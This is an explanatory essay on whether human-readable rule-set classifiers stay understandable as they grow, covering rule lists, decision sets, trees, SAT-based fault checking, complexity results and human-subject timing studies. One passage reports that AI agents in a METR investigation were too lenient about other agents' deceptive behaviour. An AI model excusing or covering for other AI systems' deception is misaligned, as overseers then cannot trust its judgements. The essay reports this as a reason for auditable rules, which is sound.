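# Human-Readable Rule Sets as Classifiers: Whether They Stay Understandable as They Grow and Are Revised

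## What a written rule set is and what it means to understand one

A written rule set sorts cases into classes using if-then statements, written in words or code that a person can read. A bank might use one to screen loan applications, or a hospital to pick out the patients who need a doctor first. Engineers wrote them by hand for the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. Researchers later built algorithms that learn the rules from past examples, and some people now have language models write them.

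Rule sets are attractive as classifiers because people can see how they decide. A set of five lines is easy to read. After fifty rounds of revision, most of which added an exception to fix a mistake, a set might have 200 lines. Each line may still be clear English, but a reader may not be able to tell what the lines do together or why line 140 is there. Whether anyone still understands the set depends largely on what "understanding" means.

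### A small rule list

Take an invented example. A shop wants to sort messages from its customers into urgent and ordinary, and its staff write this:

1. If the message reports a safety hazard, it is urgent.
2. Else, if it only asks about delivery, it is ordinary.
3. Else, if it reports a double charge, it is urgent.
4. Else it is ordinary.

A customer writes, "The kettle I bought from you gave me an electric shock." The reader starts at the top, finds that rule 1 matches, marks the message urgent and stops. Another customer writes, "When will my order arrive? I also see that you took the money twice." Rule 1 fails because there is no hazard. Rule 2 fails because of the word "only", since the message asks about delivery but also reports a double charge. Rule 3 matches, so the reader marks the message urgent.

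Each of the first three lines is a rule that assigns a class if its conditions hold. A condition is a single test, and a rule may join several with "and". Line 4 has no condition and gives the default class, which applies when no rule matches. This is a rule list because the lines have a fixed order and the first match decides the class. In a decision set, the rules have no order and each applies on its own, so the set needs a stated way to choose when matching rules give different classes.

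Suppose the staff discover that many complaints about double charges come from customers whose bank shows a temporary hold beside the real payment. They add "unless the second charge is still pending" to rule 3. This is an exception, a condition that stops the rule from applying to some cases it would otherwise match.

People can misread even a list of this size. *Rule Lists*, an explanatory web page for CORELS, an algorithm that learns such lists, has a four-line example about who likes sports. Anyone over 25 does not; else anyone in the eastern United States does not; else anyone who wears glasses does not; everyone else does. The page correctly concludes that a 50-year-old woman who lives in the west and wears glasses does not like sports. It then concludes that the same woman at 24 would like sports, which is wrong because her glasses still match the third rule. One slip doesn't show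 how often people misread rule lists, but this one came from people who know them well.

A rule's coverage is the number or share of cases it matches, and rule precision is the share of those cases it classifies correctly. Suppose the shop's staff have marked 200 old messages with the right class. If rule 3 matches 20 of the messages that rules 1 and 2 let through, its coverage is 20 messages, or 10 percent. If 17 of those 20 really were urgent, its precision is 85 percent.

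A rule with higher precision usually has lower coverage. Lecture slides from Simon's Rock, an American college, use a table of ten tax records, each with the class "yes" or "no". The rule "if single, then no" matches four records and is right about two, so its coverage is 40 percent and its precision is 50 percent. Adding the condition that the person had a refund raises precision to 100 percent, but the rule then matches only one record, which is too little evidence to trust it. This is a small example of overfitting, in which a rule fits accidents of the examples at hand and so does worse on new cases.

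The usual protection is to divide the labelled cases into training, validation and held-out sets before anyone writes a rule. The rule writer studies the training cases, compares versions of the rules on the validation cases (for example, with and without the pending-charge exception), and uses the held-out cases only at the end, to measure error. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, held out a quarter of each of eight datasets in this way to test how well a language model writes rules.

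### Four things that people call transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling their models interpretable without defining the word, and argued that it covers several distinct ideas. For a rule set, it helps to separate four kinds of understanding: reading each line, working out the answer for a case, predicting how the whole set behaves, and knowing why a rule is there.

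Lipton uses the term "decomposability" for being able to understand each line. Every part of the model has a plain meaning of its own, as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" does. This kind of understanding holds up best as a rule set grows, since line 140 can be as clear as line 3. Even a short set can lack it, though. A reader who does not know what the code stands for cannot understand a condition such as "risk code B7 is present", so Lipton requires that the inputs themselves make sense to people.

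Simulatability is a person's ability to work out a model's answer for a case. Lipton's definition requires that a person can take the input and the model and step through every calculation "in reasonable time". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and requires that a person can inspect the entire model at once. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a very large number of rules would stop anyone from calculating the decision by thought alone, even if each rule is simple. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, who timed people as they checked answers against decision sets in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), found it hard to imagine that a decision tree of 5,000 nodes could be as interpretable as one of five. Lipton goes further and denies that rule-based systems are intrinsically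 interpretable, arguing that "unwieldy rule lists" may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The work needed to follow a prediction depends on the rule set's form as well as its length. Lipton distinguishes the total size of a model from the computation that one prediction takes, and the two can differ greatly. A balanced decision tree with 200 endings needs at most eight yes-or-no questions to reach any of them. In a rule list of 200 lines, a message that reaches the default has matched none of the 199 rules before it, and a person who wants to be sure of the answer has to check them all.

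Sometimes a reader needs to understand only one part of a rule set. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a lender whose model consists of hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. The full model might fill several pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only one line, perhaps "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades", which is the true and sufficient reason for the refusal. Approvals are harder to explain because the lender would have to show that none of the hundreds of grounds applied. Rudin sets that problem aside by assuming that nobody asks for reasons when they are approved.

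Predicting how the whole set behaves is harder than either. The shop's manager may want to know what share of next month's messages will be classed as urgent, or which messages will change class if someone deletes rule 2. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method in which a language model drafts and revises clinical rules, uses *P* for the rule program, the text that people can inspect and edit, and *h<sub>P</sub>* for the function from inputs to classes that results from running it. A person can know *P* by heart and still be badly wrong about *h<sub>P</sub>*. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent" that they resist comprehension even when fully disclosed. Interdependence matters because the number of pairs of lines that might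 interfere with each other grows faster than the number of lines. Four lines make six pairs, and 200 lines make 19,900.

Most of those pairs may be harmless. Jiayi Weng, a programmer who had a coding model build and maintain rule programs that play video games, argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) that a 500-line program with clean divisions and good tests can be easy to maintain, while 80 lines that all affect one another can be "a time bomb". This is a practitioner's unmeasured judgement, but it is a good reason not to judge how understandable a program is by its line count.

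Someone can have all of this and still not know why a rule is there. Lipton retells a well-known case in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Written as a rule, this would be short, clear and easy for anyone to apply. The pattern in the data was real because asthmatic patients died less often when hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Selbst and Barocas make the general point that being able to work out what a model does doesn't tell a person why its rules are what they are. To learn that, one has to look at how people developed the model. Rule 3 in the shop's list might be there because customers have a deadline for disputing a payment, or because somebody once had trouble with the card machine for a week, and its text would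 be the same in either case.

A rule set can remain understandable in one of these senses but not in another. Someone who has run the support desk for ten years may remember the reason for every exception but be unable to predict how the list will classify tomorrow's messages. A new colleague can apply the list correctly to each message without knowing why half the lines exist.

The term "algorithmic transparency" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Lipton uses it for the method that produced a model, for instance whether one can prove that the method settles on a single solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* use it for the procedure that leads from input to output. Every rule set is transparent in this second sense, however long and tangled, so the term doesn't help distinguish readable sets from unreadable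 ones.

### Who or what applies the rules

The executor of a rule set is the person, program or language model that applies it to a case. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to produce text in response to text. A prompt is the text someone gives the model, such as a set of rules followed by the message to classify.

A person can use judgement to apply the condition "reports a safety hazard" and will recognise a hazard in a message about a kettle that "bites". A conventional program needs a test it can run, such as a search for "shock", "smoke" and "burning", which will miss the kettle message and wrongly flag one that mentions a "burning question". However, the program gives the same answer to the same message every time. The rules in Kumar and colleagues' study are tests of this kind. A language model writes each one as a short piece of code,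 such as a text pattern that finds a high creatinine value in a patient's notes, but the model is not used when the finished set classifies new cases.

A language model can also take rules written in plain language and apply them itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning. An ordinary moderation classifier learns a policy only indirectly, from thousands of examples that people labelled under the written one, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. With the newer models, the developer edits the policy text instead. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that the new models need a lot of time and computing power. The policy may be clear, but the step from policy to verdict now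 happens inside a model that people can't read the way they read the policy.

Some classifiers are only partly transparent. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), a language model answers yes-or-no questions about each case, and a simple weighted formula combines the answers. Anyone can inspect the formula, but not how the model reached each answer.

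### Why anyone wants a readable classifier

Rudin's best-known argument concerns decisions that can ruin lives, such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment. Many organisations use a black box for these decisions, meaning a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret, and then add a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches the black box 90 percent of the time misleads people in the other 10 percent of cases, and they cannot tell which cases those are.

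Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. The CORELS algorithm found a list of three rules that does about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. Applied in order, the rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge can see that it does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that. COMPAS leaves out the current charge too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Having more inputs also makes clerical errors more likely. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3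 percent of forms with three.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, but this claim applies mainly to data that already come as meaningful columns, such as age and number of prior offences. Customer messages do not come in that form, so the COMPAS comparison doesn't show that a few rules could match a language model at reading them.

There are reasons besides accuracy to hesitate before giving the job to such a model. On a credit-risk task, Butler and colleagues found that a language model asked directly for a verdict did no better than chance, at 50.7 percent, and was heavily biased towards one class. They found the bias only when they counted results for each class separately, because it didn't show in the overall score. That count can be done for any classifier, readable or not, so the case supports auditing at least as much as it supports rules. An example from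 Kumar and colleagues bears more directly on readability. Safety researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, used simple text patterns to classify messages while investigating a hacking incident that involved AI agents. AI agents helped design the patterns and could have classified the messages themselves. But the same investigation had found such agents too charitable about other agents' deceptive behaviour, and a person can check a text pattern for that sort of leniency.

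U.S. federal credit laws require lenders to send notices that explain adverse decisions. In medicine, Xu and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot reasonably rely on a system whose workings are hidden from them, and that someone has to revise the decision logic whenever diagnostic criteria change.

People who can read the rules can also game them, a drawback that advocates of readability tend to play down. Rudin replies that a well-designed system rewards only real improvement, so a borrower who raises a credit score has become a better borrower. That is sometimes true, but Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by asking for higher credit limits. The shop's list is even easier to game, because a customer who learns of rule 3 can jump the queue by complaining of a double charge that never happened.

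The successful rule sets in this literature are also mostly short. The COMPAS rival has three rules, and the sets in Kumar and colleagues' study had a median of between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the set-up, which they consider well within the range that people can inspect. Rudin, who cites the old finding that people can hold about seven things in mind at once, criticises algorithms that use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. That criticism is fair when a five-condition version exists, but a shop that wrote each of its 200 lines in response to a real complaint may not have one.

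## How the form of a rule set changes what each rule says

A shop that needs 200 rules still has to choose how to combine them. The rule "if the message reports a double charge, it is urgent" classifies different messages depending on whether it is part of a list, a decision set or a tree. The form also determines where a reader has to look to find out why a message got its class.

A decision tree starts with one question, and each answer leads to another question or to a class. With nested exceptions, each rule has its own exceptions, which can have exceptions too. With weighted rules, every matching rule adds or subtracts points, and the total determines the class.

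| Form | What a reader checks to explain one case | What a new rule can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | The rule that matched, and the failure of every rule above it | Every rule below it |
| Decision set | The rule that matched, and any other matching rule that might outrank it | Cases it shares with rules for another class |
| Decision tree | The answers along one path | The branches where someone adds it |
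| Nested exceptions | The rule, then the exceptions under it, level by level | Only cases that its parent rule matches |
| Weighted rules | Every rule that matched, with its points | Any case it matches whose total was near the cut-off |

The table covers only logic, so it doesn't show which form people find easiest. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) lists experiments in which readers did best with tables, trees or structured text, depending on the task.

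### The hidden part of a rule list

The word "else" at the start of the shop's rule 3 stands for the failure of rules 1 and 2. Written out in full, the rule is: if the message reports no safety hazard, does not only ask about delivery, and reports a double charge, it is urgent. In general, if *C<sub>k</sub>* stands for the conditions of rule *k*, that rule decides a case only when this holds:

*C<sub>k</sub>* and not *C*<sub>1</sub> and not *C*<sub>2</sub> and … and not *C<sub>k−1</sub>*

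*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) bases its whole treatment of lists on this formula. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) gives an example with flights. One rule assigns a 35 percent chance of delay to evening departures from a large hub. If that rule stands below a rule about snow in winter, it applies only to flights that the snow rule doesn't cover, a condition missing from its text.

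The hidden part grows with every line. Take ten rules with two conditions each, *a* and *b*, and suppose no condition appears twice. Rule 10 decides a case if its own two conditions hold and each of the nine earlier rules fails:

*a*<sub>10</sub> and *b*<sub>10</sub> and (not *a*<sub>1</sub> or not *b*<sub>1</sub>) and … and (not *a*<sub>9</sub> or not *b*<sub>9</sub>)

A rule with two conditions fails as soon as one of them is false. A reader therefore needs one or two checks for each of the nine earlier rules, plus two for rule 10 itself, which makes between 11 and 20 checks in all. Rewriting rule 10 as stand-alone rules that use only "and" can produce as many as 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 rules of eleven conditions each, because each one combines rule 10's two conditions with a choice of one failed condition from every earlier rule. Nobody reads a list that way, but the expansion shows how much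 of rule 10's meaning depends on the rules before it.

A reader who only wants to know the class can ignore any earlier rule that gives the same class as the rule being read. Rules 1 and 3 of the shop's list both give "urgent", so whether a double charge is urgent does not depend on rule 1. If five of the nine earlier rules in the longer list give the same class as rule 10, only the other four have to fail. That leaves at most 10 conditions to check and 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 conjunctions. A list in which most rules share a class therefore has fewer hidden conditions than its length suggests.

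An explanation should include the earlier rules that matter. Quoting only the matching rule leaves open whether an earlier rule applied, so *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) requires a correct reason to include facts that keep the earlier rule from applying.

### Where a new rule goes

Suppose the shop's staff keep answering the same customers twice, so they write a new rule: "If a colleague is already handling the customer's case, it is ordinary." Everyone understands and agrees with the rule, but they still have to decide where it goes in the rule set.

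Adding a rule to an ordered list can change when the old rules apply without changing their text, and the effect depends on where the new rule goes. Suppose the new rule makes a message ordinary if a colleague is already handling the customer's case. At the top of the list, it makes every message from such a customer ordinary, even a report that a replacement kettle has started to smoke. All the rules below it then apply only if no colleague is handling the case, although that condition is not in their text. Between rules 2 and 3, the new rule doesn't affect hazards and overrides only rule 3, so a double charge is no longer urgent if a colleague is handling the case. Just above the default, it changes nothing, because any message that gets that far would have been ordinary anyway.

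Network engineers know that a rule's effect can depend on its position in a list. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) asked the language model GPT-4 to add one rule to a three-rule list that controls which routes a router accepts. The model wrote the rule correctly, but it could go in any of four positions. The router accepted one route with the new rule at the top of the list and refused the same route with the rule at the bottom. The request didn't specify a position, so a better model would not have helped.

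Mondal and colleagues also counted how often order could matter in practice. They examined 11,088 lists of rules that control which traffic may pass through a university's network. In 37.7 percent of them, at least two rules matched the same traffic, but one allowed it and the other blocked it. Many of these conflicts must be deliberate, because people normally write an exception in a list by putting a narrow permission above a broad ban. If we exclude pairs in which one rule matches only traffic that the other also matches, the figure falls to about 18.6 percent. A single list at a large cloud provider had more than 100 overlapping pairs.

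To place a new rule in an ordered list, the method asks the user about cases instead of positions. It collects the old rules that overlap with the new one, picks the middle one, and asks the user to classify a case that matches both it and the new rule. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so 15 overlapping rules need only four questions. The prototype compares only the top and bottom of a list, but the idea would suit the shop. "A customer whose case is open reports a smoking kettle. Is that urgent?" is much easier to answer than "Should this be rule 1 or rule 3?" If the answers fit no single position, the new rule needs different conditions.

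### Decision sets and their overlaps

In a decision set, adding the new rule does not change the meaning of the others. "If the message reports a double charge, it is urgent" still applies to every message that reports a double charge. However, such a message from a customer with an open case now matches two rules that assign opposite classes.

The shop could rank the classes so that "urgent" beats "ordinary". But "ordinary" is also the default, so no rule for "ordinary" could ever change an answer, and the new rule would be useless. The staff would have to write the open-case exception into the double-charge rule and any other rule it should restrict. The rule set would then contain only grounds for calling a message urgent. Several learning methods that Yang and van Leeuwen review produce only one-class sets like this, which cannot contain a conflict. Like the lender's grounds for refusal,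 these sets have the drawback that only one of the two classes is easy to explain.

Alternatively, the shop could rank the rules, with hazards above open cases and open cases above double charges. This gives the answers the shop wants, but it makes order matter again. Yang and van Leeuwen think the result is even harder to trace than a list, because the clause "unless a higher-ranked rule also matches" appears nowhere in the printed set. Their complaint is fair for methods that rank rules by a statistic such as accuracy, but weaker if the shop prints a priority number beside each rule. Even then, stand-alone rules are less independent than they look. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a rulebook that settles conflicts by ranking the classes. Widening a rule for a high-ranking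 class therefore takes cases away from the others, although the paper argues that people can edit each rule of such a set without checking the rest.

Yang and van Leeuwen propose a method that doesn't require ranking the rules. Suppose a flight leaves a large hub on a snowy December evening. The snow rule gives a 72 percent chance of delay and the hub rule gives 35 percent. Their method takes all past flights that satisfied either rule's conditions and uses the share of those that were late. Each rule keeps its written meaning. However, the resulting number appears in neither rule, and evening flights in good weather may dominate the pool, which is a strange basis for a prediction about a plane in a snowstorm. Their learning method reduces this problem by favouring sets in which overlapping rules nearly agree. People who write rules by hand often want overlapping rules to disagree, because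 that is how they express exceptions.

### Trees, exceptions and points

Every case follows exactly one path through a decision tree, so two rules can't conflict and no case is left over. But a tree may have to repeat the same test on different paths. Suppose a message is urgent if it reports either a late parcel for a business customer or a double charge on a settled payment. A tree that first checks for late parcels has to check for double charges in two places, once for messages with no late parcel and once for messages about private customers' late parcels. Anyone who changes the double-charge rule has to find and change both copies.

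A path can also contain conditions that the answer doesn't need, called padding here. A private customer with a late parcel and a double charge on a settled payment goes through four questions, although the last two answers are enough. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva use a function of this shape in their paper on lists. Padding is common in trees that algorithms learn from data. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports trees in which padded paths cover as much as 98 percent of all possible inputs. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that for some functions every tree must have padded paths, whatever algorithm builds it, and that there is no limit to how much padding they may need.

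Nested exceptions put the conditions that override a rule directly under it, as in "a double charge is urgent, unless the second charge is still pending, unless it has been pending for more than ten days". A reader starts with the rule and works inwards until an exception doesn't apply. Because this rule covers only double charges, adding exceptions under it can't change how a complaint about a smoking kettle is classified. Ripple-down rules, a method for maintaining rule sets over many years, rely on this property.

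In ordinary English, though, "unless" can mean either that a rule is switched off or that it is reversed. Suppose a later rule makes every threat of legal action urgent, and a customer with a pending double charge threatens to sue. If the exception only switches off the double-charge rule, the reader goes on to the later rule and the message is urgent. If the exception reverses the rule, the message is ordinary and the reader stops there. The people who write the rules have to choose one meaning and state it.

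In a weighted rule set, each matching rule adds or subtracts points, and the total decides the class. The shop might give 5 points for a hazard, 3 for a double charge, minus 2 if the second charge is pending, and 1 if the customer has written three times this week, and call a message urgent at 2 points or more. A pending double charge scores 1 and is ordinary. The same complaint from someone who has written three times scores 2 and is urgent. The third message raised the score to the threshold, but it would not have been enough without the double charge, so only the full sum explains the result. This form is designed for several rules to match the same case. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) examined sets from Boomer, a program that learns rules and adds up their votes. They found that 99 percent of the pairs of rules with different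 outputs could match the same case.

### Faults that build up as a set grows

People who add a rule in a hurry rarely reread the other 199. Four kinds of fault can result, and two lines are enough to show each of them. An unreachable rule can never decide a case:

> If the message reports a double charge, it is urgent.
> Else, if it reports a double charge on a gift card, it is ordinary.

Somebody meant the second line as an exception and put it too low. A redundant rule can decide cases, but nothing changes if someone deletes it:

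> Else, if it only asks about delivery, it is ordinary.
> Else it is ordinary.

The shop's rule 2 is redundant, even though rule 3 comes between it and the default. A message that only asks about delivery cannot also report a double charge, so without rule 2 it would not match rule 3 and would still be ordinary by default. Deleting rule 2 would therefore not change any message's class. It may still be wise to keep the rule, because if someone later adds "else, if the message mentions a deadline, it is urgent" below it, rule 2 will keep delivery questions that mention a deadline ordinary.

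Two rules are contradictory if they give different classes to the same case and nothing settles which one wins:

> If the message reports a double charge, it is urgent.
> If a colleague is already handling the case, it is ordinary.

In a rule list the upper line would simply win, whether or not anyone had thought about it. A gap is a case that no rule matches:

> If the order cost less than £50, it is ordinary.
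> If the order cost more than £50, it is urgent.

If one rule covers orders under £50 and another covers orders over £50, an order of exactly £50 matches neither. A default rule would give it a class, but would also hide that nobody had considered it.

### Finding faults with a solver

If the rules are code, a program can search for these faults. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Each fault then becomes a question for the solver:

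- Can any case satisfy the conditions of rule *k* while all the earlier rules fail? If not, rule *k* is unreachable.
- Can any case satisfy two rules that give different classes? If so, they may contradict each other.
- Can any case fail every rule? If so, there is a gap, or the default has work to do.
- Can any case satisfy this rule of a decision set without also satisfying another rule for the same class? If not, this rule is redundant.

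Siala and colleagues checked for conflicting and redundant rules in decision sets learned with Orange, a data-analysis program. The sets had 175 rules on average. About half of the pairs of rules that predicted different classes conflicted, meaning that both rules could match the same case. Redundant rules were much rarer, appearing in 16 of 127 sets. Finding every conflicting pair took 76 seconds on average, although 12 sets reached the one-hour time limit, so a team could usually run the check after every revision. Because an algorithm wrote these sets, the results don't show how often such faults arise when people revise rules by hand.

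A solver can also compare two versions of a rule set by looking for a case that they classify differently. If it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent for every possible input. Suppose the shop's programmer deletes rule 2 and asks for a difference. The solver finds a message with no hazard that only asks about delivery and also reports a double charge. The old version classifies it as ordinary and the new one as urgent. No such message can exist, because one that only asks about delivery can't also report a double charge, but the solver hasn't been given that fact. The programmer adds it and runs the comparison again, and the solver proves the versions equivalent. Siala and colleagues include such background facts in all their checks, for example that nobody without a job has a salary above 50,000.

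The proof covers how the conditions combine, not whether each condition is a good test. Two equivalent versions that search for hazards using the same words will both miss the kettle that "bites".

Rules in plain language are not precise enough for a solver to analyze. Changing "reports a safety hazard" to "describes something dangerous" may change the class of a message about a wobbly chair, but no formula can determine whether it does. The only way to check is to apply both versions to the same messages and compare the results. If they agree on 300 messages picked at random, one can be about 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 in 100. That may not be enough assurance if fewer than 1 in 100 messages involve hazards.

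A rule set can also combine plain language with code. The executor answers each plain-language condition separately with yes or no, much as the language model does in Butler and colleagues' classifier, and code combines the answers. A solver can then check the code. This works only as long as nobody rewords a condition and the executor's answer to one condition doesn't depend on which other rules it has read.

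### How hard it is to find the shortest reason

A sufficient reason for a class is a set of facts about a case that guarantees that class, whatever the other facts are. In the shop's original list, "it reports a safety hazard" is a sufficient reason for "urgent". A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any fact from it would make it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer facts.

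The rule that matched doesn't always supply the smallest reason. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's paper on lists has an abstract example that translates into a shop's terms like this:

1. If a colleague is handling the case and the charge is pending, it is ordinary.
2. Else, if money is missing, it is urgent.
3. Else it is ordinary.

Suppose a message satisfies both conditions of rule 1, and no money is missing. The reader stops at rule 1 and gives its two conditions as the reason the message is not urgent. But "no money is missing" would have been enough, because only rule 2 leads to "urgent", and it requires missing money. This shorter reason comes from rule 2, which the reader never reached.

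One can easily test a proposed reason against a tree by crossing out every branch that contradicts the chosen facts and checking whether all the remaining endings give the same class. To get a minimal reason, one starts with all the facts and drops them one by one, putting back any that turn out to be necessary. But finding the smallest reason for a decision tree is NP-complete, as Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. No known method is fast on every large tree, and one could exist only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that finding a reason that is nearly the smallest is hard too.

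Finding reasons is harder still for lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that, unless P = NP, no fast general method finds even a minimal reason for a list, and the same holds for decision sets. It can be hard even to tell whether a list gives any case a certain class, or whether its default is ever used. To see why, consider a puzzle made of demands such as "A or B" and "C or not B". It can be turned into a list with one rule per demand, which gives "no" when that demand fails, and "yes" as the default. Some case gets "yes" exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and solving such puzzles is the standard example of a hard problem.

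Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, found that explaining the decisions of rule lists and rule sets stays hard even if every rule is short, but becomes manageable if there are few rules. Siala and colleagues showed that if a decision set has no conflicts and no needless conditions, the matching rule's conditions are already a minimal reason for the decision and the reader doesn't have to compute one, at least when the rule's class differs from the default.

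These results don't rank the forms in one order from easy to hard, because the difficulty depends on the question asked. If each rule in a points system has a single condition, as in the shop's example, the smallest reason is easy to find by taking the facts that contribute most to the result until the rest can no longer overturn it. By that measure, Barceló and colleagues found such systems easier to explain than trees. But they found that calculating what share of all possible cases gets a certain class is easy for trees and hard for points systems. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) found that it is hard to pick a minimal set of facts that probably fixes the class of one case, even with a tree, but that there is a fast method for picking facts that do so on average over all cases.

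These proofs concern how hard it is to find short reasons in the worst case as rule sets grow. They don't show that people can't follow lists. Working out the class takes a single pass through the rules in any of the forms. A list of ten rules with 20 yes-or-no conditions has about a million possible cases, and a computer can try them all. Real lists have also proved easier than the worst case. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's solver found every minimal reason for every case in 360 learned lists, the longest of which had 2,055 rules, within half an hour per list. Barceló and colleagues say they do not claim to have measured human understanding.

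The proofs give a reason not to expect a person to find the shortest explanation by reading a long list. A tool will usually find a minimal explanation, but it may not be short enough to help. In Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's experiments, the average length of a minimal explanation went as high as 15.8 facts. Explanations of what would have to be different for the case to get another class never averaged more than 2.8 facts, and they may be more useful to a customer who wants a message moved up the queue.

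## Testing whether people can follow a rule set

It takes an experiment to find out whether a new clerk will apply 30 rules correctly when busy, because worst-case proofs don't show this. Researchers give people the rules and some cases, then record how many answers are wrong and how long each one takes.

### Questions to put to a reader

Suppose the shop wants to test a new colleague on its list, including the exception for pending charges. In a simulation question, the simplest kind, the colleague reads a message from a customer whose second charge is still pending and says whether it is urgent or ordinary. In a verification question, the colleague sees the same message already marked "urgent" and says whether that follows from the rules. In a counterfactual question, the colleague says whether the answer would change if one fact were different, for example if the second charge had gone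 through.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, used all three kinds. They recorded whether each answer was right, how many seconds it took, and how hard the person rated the question, from 1 to 5. Other researchers also ask people how confident they are, which can reveal readers who are wrong without knowing it.

Test cases should be hard to answer correctly without the rules. Anyone would call a smoking kettle urgent without reading rule 1, so a correct answer doesn't show that they can follow the list. In a pilot study for *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021), the rules predicted diabetes, and participants guessed the answers by intuition while hardly looking at the rules. The researchers then replaced features such as age with the names of minerals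 and invented a disease for the rules to predict.

Lage and colleagues wrote rules about aliens, with a different alien for each question, so that nobody could use what they knew about food or medicine. This gives a clean test of simulatability, but it can't test whether readers know why a rule is there, because an invented rule has no history. A shop has to test its rules on customer messages, but it can choose ones where the rules and common sense disagree, such as a furious complaint about a late parcel, which the list classifies as ordinary.

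### What slows readers down

The most detailed measurements come from Narayanan and colleagues in 2018 and Lage and colleagues in 2019, whose teams shared most of their members. Both used small decision sets about aliens. In one version the rules matched an alien's situation to foods it would accept, and in the other they matched symptoms to medicines. The 2018 team asked only verification questions. It recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 452. The 2019 team asked all three kinds of question, recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367.

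The researchers varied the number of lines (2 to 10), the number of items after "then" (2 or 5), the number of newly defined concepts (1 to 5), and how often the relevant conditions appeared in the set. For example, one line might define an alien as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news, and another line might use "windy" as a condition. Alternatively, the second line could include "coughing or checking the news" directly.

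The table gives the average change, in seconds, in the time people took to reach a right answer.

| Change to the rules | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item after "then" | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named and defined | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
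| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

An extra line had about three times as large an effect in 2018 as in 2019, so a team can't assume that either figure applies to its own rules. Some of the 2019 effects are also uncertain. After a correction for the number of tests, extra lines had a statistically significant effect only in the medical version, and repeated conditions had no significant effect in either version.

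The figures are weak evidence about long conditions, because the researchers lengthened the part after "then". They chose that part because readers could skim the conditions for the words they needed but had to read the outcome in full. The shop's rules all end in a single word, so its staff would need a separate test of what happens when a rule has six conditions.

Both teams had expected people to be quicker when a new concept had its own name and definition, but people were 8 to 15 seconds slower than when the rule spelled the concept out. A reader who meets "windy" has to find the definition and then return to the rule. But the participants had never seen these concepts before, and in the 2019 study each one appeared only twice in a rule set. Staff who have used the term "settled double charge" in thirty rules for a year probably no longer look it up, and one definition is easier to revise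 than thirty copies. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity or frequent use changes the result.

In pilot studies, Narayanan and colleagues found that people seemed to follow rules more easily when they were shown as separate lines rather than paragraphs, and that colouring the conditions and outcomes differently helped. A company policy written as continuous prose may therefore be harder to apply than the same policy set out as rules.

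### Slower answers and wrong answers

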